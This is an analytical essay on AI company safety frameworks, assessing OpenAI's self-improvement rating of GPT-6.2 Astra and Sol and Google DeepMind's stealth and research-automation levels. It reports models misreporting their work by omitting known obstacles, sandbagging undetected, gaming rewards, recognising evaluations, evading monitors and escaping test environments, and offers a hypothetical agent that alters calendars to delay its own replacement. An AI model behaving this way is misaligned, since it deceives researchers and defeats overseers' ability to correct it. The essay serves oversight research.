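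The Secondary Stage tests are closer to small projects. In NanoGPT, the model tries to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. In PostTrainBench Lite, it tries to improve a trained model at a particular task within fixed limits on time and computing power. In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on competition data, and OpenAI ranks that model's predictions against reference solutions.

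Evaluators can score all five tests against a known answer or a number. Carlsmith expects AI to master this kind of work early. None of them requires the model to judge whether a safety argument holds or whether an experiment is worth running, as conceptual alignment research would.

thezvi thought the tests too few to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with the staff's experience of using the model. He saw a "huge jump" in the NanoGPT score and took it as a sign of how quickly AI becomes very helpful at a task once it is good enough. Jumps of this kind are bad for a warning system, because a company that sees poor scores in one generation and strong ones in the next gets no reading in between that would tell it to prepare. Some other scores fell, and thezvi wished OpenAI had been more curious about the reasons.

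Astra and Sol are close on broader measures. According to thezvi, the gap is very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Any threshold will sometimes separate models with similar abilities, and Astra may be much better at the specific research tests. But Sol can probably do a good deal of the same work, and many OpenAI employees already use it as their default model for technical tasks.

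Sol's rating is also the less secure of the two if the models recognise tests and hold back. thezvi suspects that Astra did this in biology, where OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Different test questions could also explain the disagreement, but if thezvi is right, Sol may have held back on the research tests too.

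### The "research intern" of September

Ten weeks before the rating, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is not a level in the Preparedness Framework, and reaching it triggered no safeguard. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days before the announcement, did not have a High rating.

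Most of the September evidence concerned how much researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were logging 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas in June their total had still been below the humans'. Agents took part in all six of Epoch AI's phases of AI research, but seldom did high-level planning. Researchers also asked agents for debugging help they used to get from colleagues. One team closed its human-staffed support sessions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*.

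According to the same article, a person still had to step in more than half the time on jobs that take a human four to eight hours. This is still consistent with the claim about tasks that take days, because the definition allows for human direction, and an intern who gets help every few hours can finish a week-long project.

Such help is useful for correction as well as for the work itself, because each time an agent gets stuck, a researcher has a reason to look at what it has been doing. The support sessions were probably useful in a similar way, since colleagues saw problems that were not their own. As agents improve, a company loses these chances to notice problems unless it deliberately replaces them.

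### How often agents finish a task alone

On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller study, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' tasks on their own. It groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By these estimates, agents still failed or needed help with more than half of the tasks in each group in October.

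Success varied greatly with the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are single kinds of task.

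| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents are thus most reliable at monitoring training runs, presumably for technical faults, and much less reliable at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For now, this is fairly good for people's ability to correct AI, because a flaw in an evaluation environment can mislead everyone who relies on the results, and people still have to do much of the work of building these environments.

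The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices may explain part of the rise in success. Suppose that agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring at 79% success and serving code at 25%, and never improved at either. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would still rise from about 30% to 52%, nearly as large an increase as OpenAI observed for the shorter tasks. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Repeating a fixed set of tasks each month would help separate real improvement from changes in task choice, although models might eventually recognise the tasks.

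In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the study to argue that AI is much weaker at real work than benchmarks imply. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives close to nine hours, 33 times as long. Naam attributes much of the gap to the way benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, which is also a fair criticism of the five tests in the system card. His argument doesn't refute the High rating, because the rating is about how much a model helps. A model that has to ask a researcher a question every quarter of an hour can still save that researcher a lot of time.

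The study also shows that the use of agents has grown much faster than the pace of progress. According to the Russian article, agent time per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) dates the starting point to May. By OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate, which covers the period since late 2024, is 14. Agent time therefore grew elevenfold, while the trend in capabilities was about 17% steeper. The two estimates cover different periods, and most of the increase in agent time came too late to affect many finished models. Still, a 17% difference is far below the fivefold pace that defines Critical.

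Agent time has a more immediate effect on supervision. At 5.7 workdays, each researcher's agents do about 46 hours of work a day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it, down from two hours in May. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Automated checks can make up some of the difference, but the quality of supervision then depends on how good those checks are.

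OpenAI's documented effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, as it hired people and moved researchers from other work. The effort grew faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The increase is substantial for a research organisation, but it would be easier to judge if OpenAI also published how much agent misbehaviour these people find.

### What the researchers think the agents are worth

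Infobae reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. This comparison closely follows the definition of High, which uses the same kind of engineer and baseline year. If the 28 were a random sample, the share of all researchers with this preference would very probably be above 80%.

The poll supports the rating but has several weaknesses. Infobae doesn't report how OpenAI chose the 28. The newest internal model may have been more capable than the released Astra. People may also prefer an agent for reasons other than its output, for example because it starts work at once and can run in sixteen copies.

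In a second survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each of the six does the work of about 1.67 people. The agents would then add about two-thirds of a colleague per researcher, while High requires a whole mid-career engineer. But the average member of an OpenAI research team is probably worth more than a mid-career engineer, so the agents may still meet that requirement. The calculation also assumes that people's contributions add up. The result is consistent with a model somewhere near the threshold, though it suggests a less one-sided picture than 27 out of 28.

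Human engineers also read each other's code, notice when an experiment looks wrong and can refuse to go along with it, but neither survey covers this. A laboratory that uses agents instead of hiring more engineers gets the agents' output but goes without the checks those engineers would have provided.

Researchers still credit people with nearly all the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every central idea to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited humans with every idea they named.

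AI's first reported contributions of ideas went towards making models more capable, and none were reported in safety monitoring. The sample is small and attributing ideas is subjective, but this is what one would expect if capabilities research becomes easier to automate before safety research does. That order matters for how long AI can still be corrected. The pattern may not last, since one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

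### Monitorability fell before the rating rose

The evidence on correctability begins with GPT-6 Astra, the September model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's comparison model. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors.

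OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary text. It inferred that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because the model would still have to write out the steps of a complicated plan, and a monitor could read them. It also emphasised that the tests were adversarial and that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

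The last result is encouraging, but the decline in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. Flags would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often and the flagging system caught half as large a share. Even if the model did misbehave half as often, the number of undetected cases would stay the same if the share that escaped detection doubled. OpenAI could tell these possibilities apart by planting misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the system catches, as Anthropic could for its own monitors.

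OpenAI qualified its alignment claims six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. It said readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified its measurements of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI counts only reasoning that the model writes down. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

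The November card starts from this lower base. The next table gives the main findings from OpenAI's summaries, some of which thezvi quotes. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two November models mainly with GPT-6 Astra. A dash means the summaries do not make that comparison.

| | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | GPT-6.2 Sol (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement rating | Not High | High | Not High |
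| Alignment tests | Better | Similar on most | Similar on most |
| Reporting known obstacles | — | Worse | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Better | Worse at first, then adjusted | Worse at first, then adjusted |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | — | More | — |
| Monitorability | Worse | Worse in some tests | — |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse.)

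Monitorability was therefore already declining in a model without a High rating, and it declined further in the model that received one. Someone who waited for a High rating would have learned of the problem ten weeks later than someone who read the monitoring results. Research skill and the ability to evade monitors did rise together from September to November, as they should if one is a useful proxy for the other. But that is a single comparison between two closely related models, and the earlier decline in monitorability happened entirely below the threshold.

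The comparison with Sol is less conclusive. Both November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so that problem is not specific to the model rated High. On evaluation awareness and monitorability, OpenAI's summary mentions only GPT-6.2 Astra. This could mean that the model that is better at AI research is also harder to monitor, but it could equally mean that Sol changed less from its predecessor or that OpenAI chose to emphasise its most capable model. Results for both models on the same monitoring tests would be among the most useful numbers a company could publish on this question, because the models were released together but have different ratings.

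Incomplete reporting may be the finding that matters most in practice. If an agent tells its researcher that an experiment worked but leaves out that it had to skip a step, the researcher has no reason to look further. Researchers have ten minutes to check each hour of agent work, so they depend heavily on the agent's own summary. Sol, the model many employees use by default, also reports incompletely, though it is not rated High.

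### What the rating changed

The dangers OpenAI describes from a High model mostly concern whether people can still correct AI. In one pathway the card describes, a model corrupts research that later decisions rely on. It might alter evaluation code, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI says such contributions "may look like ordinary work" and could weaken the safety measures on later models if they got through automated checks and human review. In another pathway, a research agent obtains credentials or model weights and runs without authorisation.

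These are sensible things to fear from a model that works as an engineer inside the company, even if it isn't quite as good as a mid-career engineer. Leaving known obstacles out of a report is a mild form of misleading researchers, and both November models do it more than GPT-6 Astra did.

The safeguards do not depend much on the High rating either. OpenAI writes that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models, including wider monitoring for misalignment and stronger containment during internal training and evaluation. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, which seems to be the reason for most of the protection. GPT-6 Astra already had much of this protection in September, when it was not rated High. OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the model), isolated it more strictly and monitored all its use of tools. Employees could use the model only after it passed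 alignment tests, and its use was restricted at first.

Cybersecurity is probably the better trigger for this purpose. OpenAI reserves the Critical cyber rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model with that skill is more likely to escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) than one that can speed up the training of a small language model. Sol meets the cyber threshold but not the research one, so a company that relied on the research level alone would have left it with weaker controls.

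A High rating does not stop OpenAI from proceeding once the required safeguards are in place, and the company published the rating on the day it released the model. It made its more restrictive decisions this year for other reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The same post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Those reviews assess whether the combined protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and access. They come much closer than the High rating to judging whether a model can still be corrected, and they apply whether or not the model has crossed a research threshold.

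### Whether the monitoring is enough

OpenAI argues that its layers of protection are enough in combination, so that if one fails another will prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. It does not claim that its monitors catch everything. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before a model exploits them. Once employees or customers are using the model, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

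On this view, weaker monitorability is worrying but tolerable, since a model's skill at evading monitors matters only if it would try to evade them. thezvi accepts part of this argument, granting that for now monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when given both the model's reasoning and its actions. Watching actions helps because a model that leaves an intention out of its reasoning must still act to carry it out.

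A layered defence is stronger when its layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, one in a thousand gets through all three. If everything that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, and only the third fails independently, one in a hundred gets through. Evaluation awareness could cause such overlap. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the results overstate its alignment. If it also recognises tests of the monitors, OpenAI may overestimate the monitors too. Isolation from the internet is a more independent layer, though the Hugging Face breach convinced OpenAI that it cannot rely on isolation alone.

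The internal break-out exercises have a related weakness. Any hole a team of models finds is real, and staff can close it. But a search that finds none is informative only if the models tried hard, and GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. Human testers would be slower but would not have this problem.

thezvi doubts that the current steps would be enough "if it mattered most". He expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, while the stakes rise, and so reads similar scores from one model to the next as losing ground. If evaluation awareness keeps growing without a change of course, he thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test. He also expects that monitoring the chain of thought has lost its value where it matters, or soon will, and sees no plan at OpenAI to fix this.

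Thezvi's charge that OpenAI has no plan goes too far. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, evaluates monitorability during training, and concluded in September that it needs auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought. But two consecutive Astra models became harder to monitor while OpenAI held that goal, and the company released both. A plan that set a minimum level of monitorability for release would answer the criticism better than a research programme does.

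The cause of the decline also affects how easily OpenAI could reverse it. thezvi's earlier post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI attributed little or none of the decline to recurrent depth, a technique new to GPT-6 Astra, though thezvi doubted this. In general, recurrent depth lets a model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. If the technique caused the decline, OpenAI may have to choose between monitorability and whatever performance the technique brings. OpenAI might be able to restore some monitorability by changing how it trains the model if training was the cause.

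thezvi's opinion of GPT-6.2 Astra worsened after ten days of public use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes the model as highly intelligent but poor at working out what a user wants, prone to sandbagging and gaming its rewards, and "pretty misaligned". His evidence is impressions and user comments, without the controls of a formal test, but people formed those impressions while the model was doing real work. He adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that differs from what the user intended. If he is right, this skill complicates OpenAI's oversight, in which AI investigators decide which suspicious cases reach a person.

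## Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning and machine learning research levels

From February 2025 to April 2026, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a level for models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their reasoning. The current version, 3.1, instead has one level for stealth and situational awareness, with two research thresholds above it. This order makes sense only if models learn to evade oversight before their research ability becomes dangerous.

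### Reasoning around oversight

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, added two levels for instrumental reasoning, which means working out what intermediate steps serve a goal. Most instrumental reasoning is harmless, as when an agent decides to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. But the same ability could lead an agent to conclude that it would get more done if nobody checked its work.

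Google DeepMind (2025) grouped the two levels under "deceptive alignment", its name for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, and took no position on how likely this was. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when its reasoning abilities "enable enough situational awareness" and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind defined situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches Level 2 when these two abilities are so strong that, even when people monitor outputs such as its scratchpad, "we cannot detect or rule out the risk" of it significantly undermining human control.

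Suppose an agent running a company's servers reads in an email that engineers will replace it on Friday. It could finish more of its assigned work if the replacement came later, so it changes the engineers' calendar at an hour when nobody reviews the logs. If the agent has to write out this plan before acting, an automated monitor that reads its chain of thought can catch it. Google DeepMind proposed this kind of monitor for instrumental reasoning Level 1. An agent at Level 2 might write down an innocent plan and change the calendar anyway, or work out the scheme without writing anything. Google DeepMind proposed no safeguard for this level and listed only "future work".

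Level 2 depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a model's attempts to escape correction would succeed half the time without a monitor. If the monitor stops 95% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the success rate falls to 2.5%. If the same monitor stops only 40% of such attempts by a more evasive successor, the rate is 30%. Google could therefore cross Level 2 by building a more evasive model or by letting its monitoring decay, and could get back below it by building a better monitor. Research thresholds don't depend on monitoring in this way. OpenAI's Tier 3 for loss of control also includes failed monitoring, but only in models that surpass the best human experts, whereas a Level 2 model could be mediocre at everything except evading its monitors.

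Version 2.0 included a practical test. A developer could first argue that its model was below Level 1 and so could not substantially undermine control. Once that argument failed, the developer could argue that monitoring would catch malicious behaviour, and support this with a "control evaluation", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. If neither argument worked, the model had reached Level 2. The case for safety had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so a record of good behaviour was not enough. Google DeepMind said it expected to take this approach but did not commit to it.

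Google weakened the commitment in September 2025. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept the definitions of both levels but left out the control evaluations. It changed the description of monitoring at Level 1 from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation". Google also called the whole section "illustrative only" and gave no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

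### What became of the second level

On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of harm that is "significant but not severe". The existing Critical Capability Levels mark a heightened risk of severe harm if the company adds no safeguards. Google also merged the exploratory misalignment domain with machine learning research, and gave the combined domain a Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level.

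This stealth level is Level 1 renamed, with almost the same wording, except that the model must now be able to "discover" details of its deployment instead of working them out. Google has lowered the level from critical to tracked, but it now has more effect, because Google must assess the risk when a model reaches it.

Level 2 has no counterpart in version 3.1. Google's change log records the merger and the new process for the tracked level, but not the removal of Level 2. The short April update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) mentions only the tracked levels and a fuller account of risk management. Google gives no reason in either place. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI suggests that Google merged the domains because the two risks have similar threat models and need similar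 safeguards, which would explain the merger but not the removal of a level.

The assessments that follow the stealth level may now serve part of Level 2's purpose, since Google can use them to consider whether its defences still work against the model. One advantage is that a company can revise an assessment as its monitors improve, without declaring a level crossed and then uncrossed. But critical levels have consequences that tracked levels lack. Google requires a safety case for them, sets alert thresholds slightly below them, and aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Today, a model that could get past all of Google's monitors, but was little help with AI research and posed no great danger through misuse, would be at the same tracked level as one that could barely get past basic checks.

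The table traces the levels through the three versions.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading basic oversight | Critical level, with automated monitoring | Illustrative critical level; monitoring optional | Tracked level, with periodic risk assessments |
| Evading monitoring of outputs | Critical level, no safeguard yet | Illustrative critical level, no safeguard yet | Absent |
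| Accelerating AI research | "Can or has" accelerated it, for example 2x | Has substantially accelerated it | Unchanged |
| Automating AI research | The whole research pipeline | Any team working on capabilities | Unchanged |
| Where the research levels belong | Misuse | A domain of their own | Combined with misalignment |

Version 3.1 seems to have remained the latest version until at least October. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed nothing newer in late July. In September, Rijo (2026) reported tracked tiers and stronger security in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, but both were already in the April text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, also uses tracked and critical levels.

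### How much "basic oversight" covers

The GovAI commentator welcomes the tracked levels because they make risk management start earlier, but finds the definition of the stealth level "notably vague". It is unclear which evaluations would be used to decide whether a model has reached the stealth level, which the commentator considers arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

The words "cannot rule out" are still a strength, because they put the burden of proof on Google when a result is ambiguous. The phrase "basic oversight mechanisms" is vaguer. In 2025, chain-of-thought monitoring was an addition to basic oversight. If Google now uses it routinely, it might count as basic, and a model would then have to evade it to reach the stealth level. That would raise the level towards the old Level 2 without any change in its wording. Google could prevent this by listing the mechanisms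 it means.

### Acceleration that has already happened

A model reaches ML R&D acceleration level 1, the lower of Google DeepMind's two research thresholds, if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model only had to be capable of being used this way. That version also gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example, with 2020 to 2024 as the baseline. Google DeepMind has since removed both, so it is harder to say what would count as crossing the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic's pace would fall just short of the old example, but whether it is "substantial" is a matter of opinion.

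The deletion of "can" probably matters more. Google must review a model that has reached the level before employees use it for high-risk work, such as automating machine learning research. But without "can", a model reaches the level only after it has accelerated research. Google will therefore have used the first such model for research internally before the level could require a safety case for it.

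Waiting for proof that progress has sped up makes this worse. If the pace doubles in January and Google needs eight months of results to be confident of it, its models will have advanced by September as much as they would have in sixteen months at the old rate. The model responsible for the speedup will have been helping to build its successors during those eight months.

Alert thresholds could make up for some of the delay. They are meant to warn Google that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and they can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. Google can also use its own experience of how much its models speed up research. It argues that in other fields outsiders may try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than Google does. The argument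 is sound for judging what outsiders could achieve, but it works less well if the model holds back, because Google's own progress would then understate what the model could do.

Google commits to a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It also looks for large changes in later checkpoints and manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development. But it sets no equivalent deadline for a model that only its employees use, even though the danger from research automation arises largely inside the company.

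### Replacing any capabilities team

The higher research threshold, ML R&D automation level 1, applies to a model that "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities. The model must do this at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", a tighter limit than the factor of five in Anthropic's policy. Google has kept the word "can" in this definition, so a model could cross the threshold before anyone used it that way.

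"Any team" could mean that a model crosses the threshold if it can replace at least one of Google's capabilities teams, or only if it can replace whichever one Google chooses. The stricter reading is more likely. Version 2.0 required a model to automate the whole research pipeline, and Google still justifies its strictest security recommendation by saying that such a model could quickly lead to far more powerful ones.

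Google's definition does not include alignment teams. Crossing its threshold would therefore be weaker evidence that AI can do useful alignment research than crossing Anthropic's, which covers the company's whole research staff.

### What Google must do at each level

At the stealth level, Google periodically assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once its planned safeguards are in place, but it does not say how often. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought in high-risk deployments. At the two research levels, it must also support the assessment with a safety case.

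Staff first develop safeguards, which may include limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training. They then test whether outsiders or the model itself could get around these safeguards. A governance body reviews the result before deployment, and Google may later revise its assessment in response to incidents. The table gives the main differences.

| | Stealth level | Acceleration level | Automation level |
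|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Significant | Severe | Severe |
| Evidence required | Periodic residual risk assessment | Residual risk assessment and safety case | Residual risk assessment and safety case |
| Recommended security | No set level | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Review before external or high-risk internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review before further development | No | No | No |

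The security levels follow a scale from RAND. They are mainly meant to stop people from stealing or altering a model's weights, but Google notes that they also guard against a model copying itself out of the company. Level 3 adds measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, and Level 4 isolates the weights further. In version 3.1, both build on a new Level 2+, which includes insider-risk teams and checks for tampering with training data.

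Google can, however, accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches how other companies protect similar models. Matching other companies makes some sense for theft, since a thief can go to the least protected company, but much less for a model that might copy itself, because poor security elsewhere does not make Google's model less likely to escape.

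Google improved its rule on internal use in version 3.1. Version 3.0 required review of "large scale" internal deployments, while version 3.1 requires it for "high-risk" ones, such as those used to build internal security infrastructure. A single agent that can edit the monitoring code may be more dangerous than ten thousand that suggest wording for emails, and the old rule could have left that agent unreviewed. But Google itself decides which uses are high-risk.

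The exemption for further development is harder to defend. Google can keep training a model that has reached any of these levels without showing that it can control the model, as long as the weights are adequately secured. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that it might pause deployment or further development until it had adequate safeguards, but neither later version includes this. Models can do harm before deployment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. Google might treat such tests as high-risk internal deployments and so review them, but its definition of these deployments covers releases to employees and does not mention tests.

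The GovAI commentator notes that Google says it may involve external parties but not when, in what role or with what information, whereas Anthropic commits to external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. The commentator also criticizes the new governance section for not identifying who can block a deployment or explaining what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 was somewhat clearer because it named three internal councils that might approve a response plan.

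### Where propensity comes in

Google defines all three levels by a model's abilities, regardless of what it tends to do. A model with the required abilities could reach Level 1 without ever deceiving anyone. The definitions therefore do not match Flynn and colleagues' description of the instrumental reasoning levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively".

Propensity matters once a model has reached a level. At the stealth level, Google can then accept the risk either because its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or because it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm from misalignment would require. At the research levels, propensity is one consideration in the safety case, not a separate ground for acceptance. In terms of the earlier calculation, whether a model reaches the stealth level depends on q, the chance that an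 attempt to escape correction succeeds without extra safeguards. The later assessment can also take account of p, the chance that the model makes the attempt.

Leaving propensity out of the definition is sensible, as it is in Anthropic's high-stakes threshold. But the second ground for acceptance has a weakness, because Google would be relying on evidence of good behaviour from the models most able to fake it. A model at the stealth level is, by definition, good at discovering facts about its situation, including that it is being tested.

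Suppose, using invented figures, that Google initially sees a 5% chance that a model has dangerous propensities, and that a safe model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model can recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.7%.

Google can also consider how often models have actually misbehaved. Version 2.0 was safer in this respect, because the argument had to work for a model that was trying to undermine control.

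### Whether stealth comes before dangerous research ability

Google describes the stealth level as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin, and the research thresholds as "higher capability levels" at which those risks may become severe. But evading oversight and doing research are different abilities, and a model could become capable of research first.

In version 3.0, Google treated research skill as the greater danger because it may come with a greater ability to undermine human control and because it gives companies an incentive to deploy models more widely. Flynn and colleagues add that companies are likely to build these models into the development and deployment of AI. A model that is good at research would therefore have more opportunities to do harm, but it hasn't necessarily passed the stealth level, and a stealthy model without research skill might still do severe harm.

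AI could well accelerate research before any model can deceive a monitor. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from one model. Thousands of narrow agents with no ability to deceive a monitor might double the pace of progress by tuning training settings. Google's scheme would still mostly work, because the acceleration level requires a safety case whether or not a model has reached the stealth level, and the case would be easier to make for agents with so little ability to resist correction. But the agents might make unintentional mistakes faster than people could correct them.

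A model could also become very good at evasion while remaining unremarkable at research. Google's scheme handles this case poorly, because Google might strengthen its safeguards after the risk assessment but would not have to make a safety case. Such a model could do severe harm without building its own successor, for example if it had access to security systems or was one of the monitors that oversee other models.

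The little evidence available is consistent with Google's order. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor before any of its released models had reached High for self-improvement. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the stealth level, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. However, these cases concern only the first signs of stealth and don't show how much further it could develop before a model crosses a research threshold. Google could avoid guessing by restoring a critical level for stealth and requiring a safety case whenever its monitoring failed a control evaluation, regardless of how good the model was at research.

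## How Google DeepMind tests Gemini against its levels

Google had not declared that any Gemini model, up to and including its September 2026 flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached the stealth level or either research threshold. But it has become less confident that its models are below the stealth level. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the skills to undermine human control. That conclusion relied on the argument that a model too weak to scheme successfully cannot do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. By October 2026 Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the stealth level.

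### Why inability would make a model safe

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out the argument as a safety case. They assume a model has bad goals and ask what abilities it would need to do severe harm while hiding those goals. It would have to understand its circumstances well enough to choose a workable plan, which they call basic situational awareness. It would also have to get past a company's default oversight, such as code review and security monitoring. Such oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. They therefore reason that a model would need the stealth of a top human, which they put at the 95th percentile.

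A model would need both abilities, so showing that it lacks either one is enough. A model that understood its situation perfectly but was bad at hiding its actions would still count as safe.

The weakest premise is the comparison with employees, which assumes that people oversee models at least as closely as they oversee staff. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could lead to a wrong estimate of how much stealth a model needs. OpenAI's researchers have about ten minutes to check each hour of their agents' work, and if Google's staff have similarly little time, a model could need much less skill to escape notice. A model also needs less stealth if it can do damage before anyone can respond. This matters more now that the Wall Street Journal has reported, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, that Gemini models escaped a testing environment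 and hacked three companies.

### What the sixteen challenges measure

Five challenges measure stealth. In each, the model has an official task, a secret side task and some form of oversight. One tests whether the model can hide that it has interfered with a user's plans, a second whether it can steer a person's hiring decision without raising suspicion, and a third whether it can judge when breaking a rule is worth the risk of a penalty. The other two test whether it can pass on forbidden information in monitored emails. The monitors see what the model does but not its chain of thought, because the researchers want their argument to hold even for a company that doesn't read its models' reasoning.

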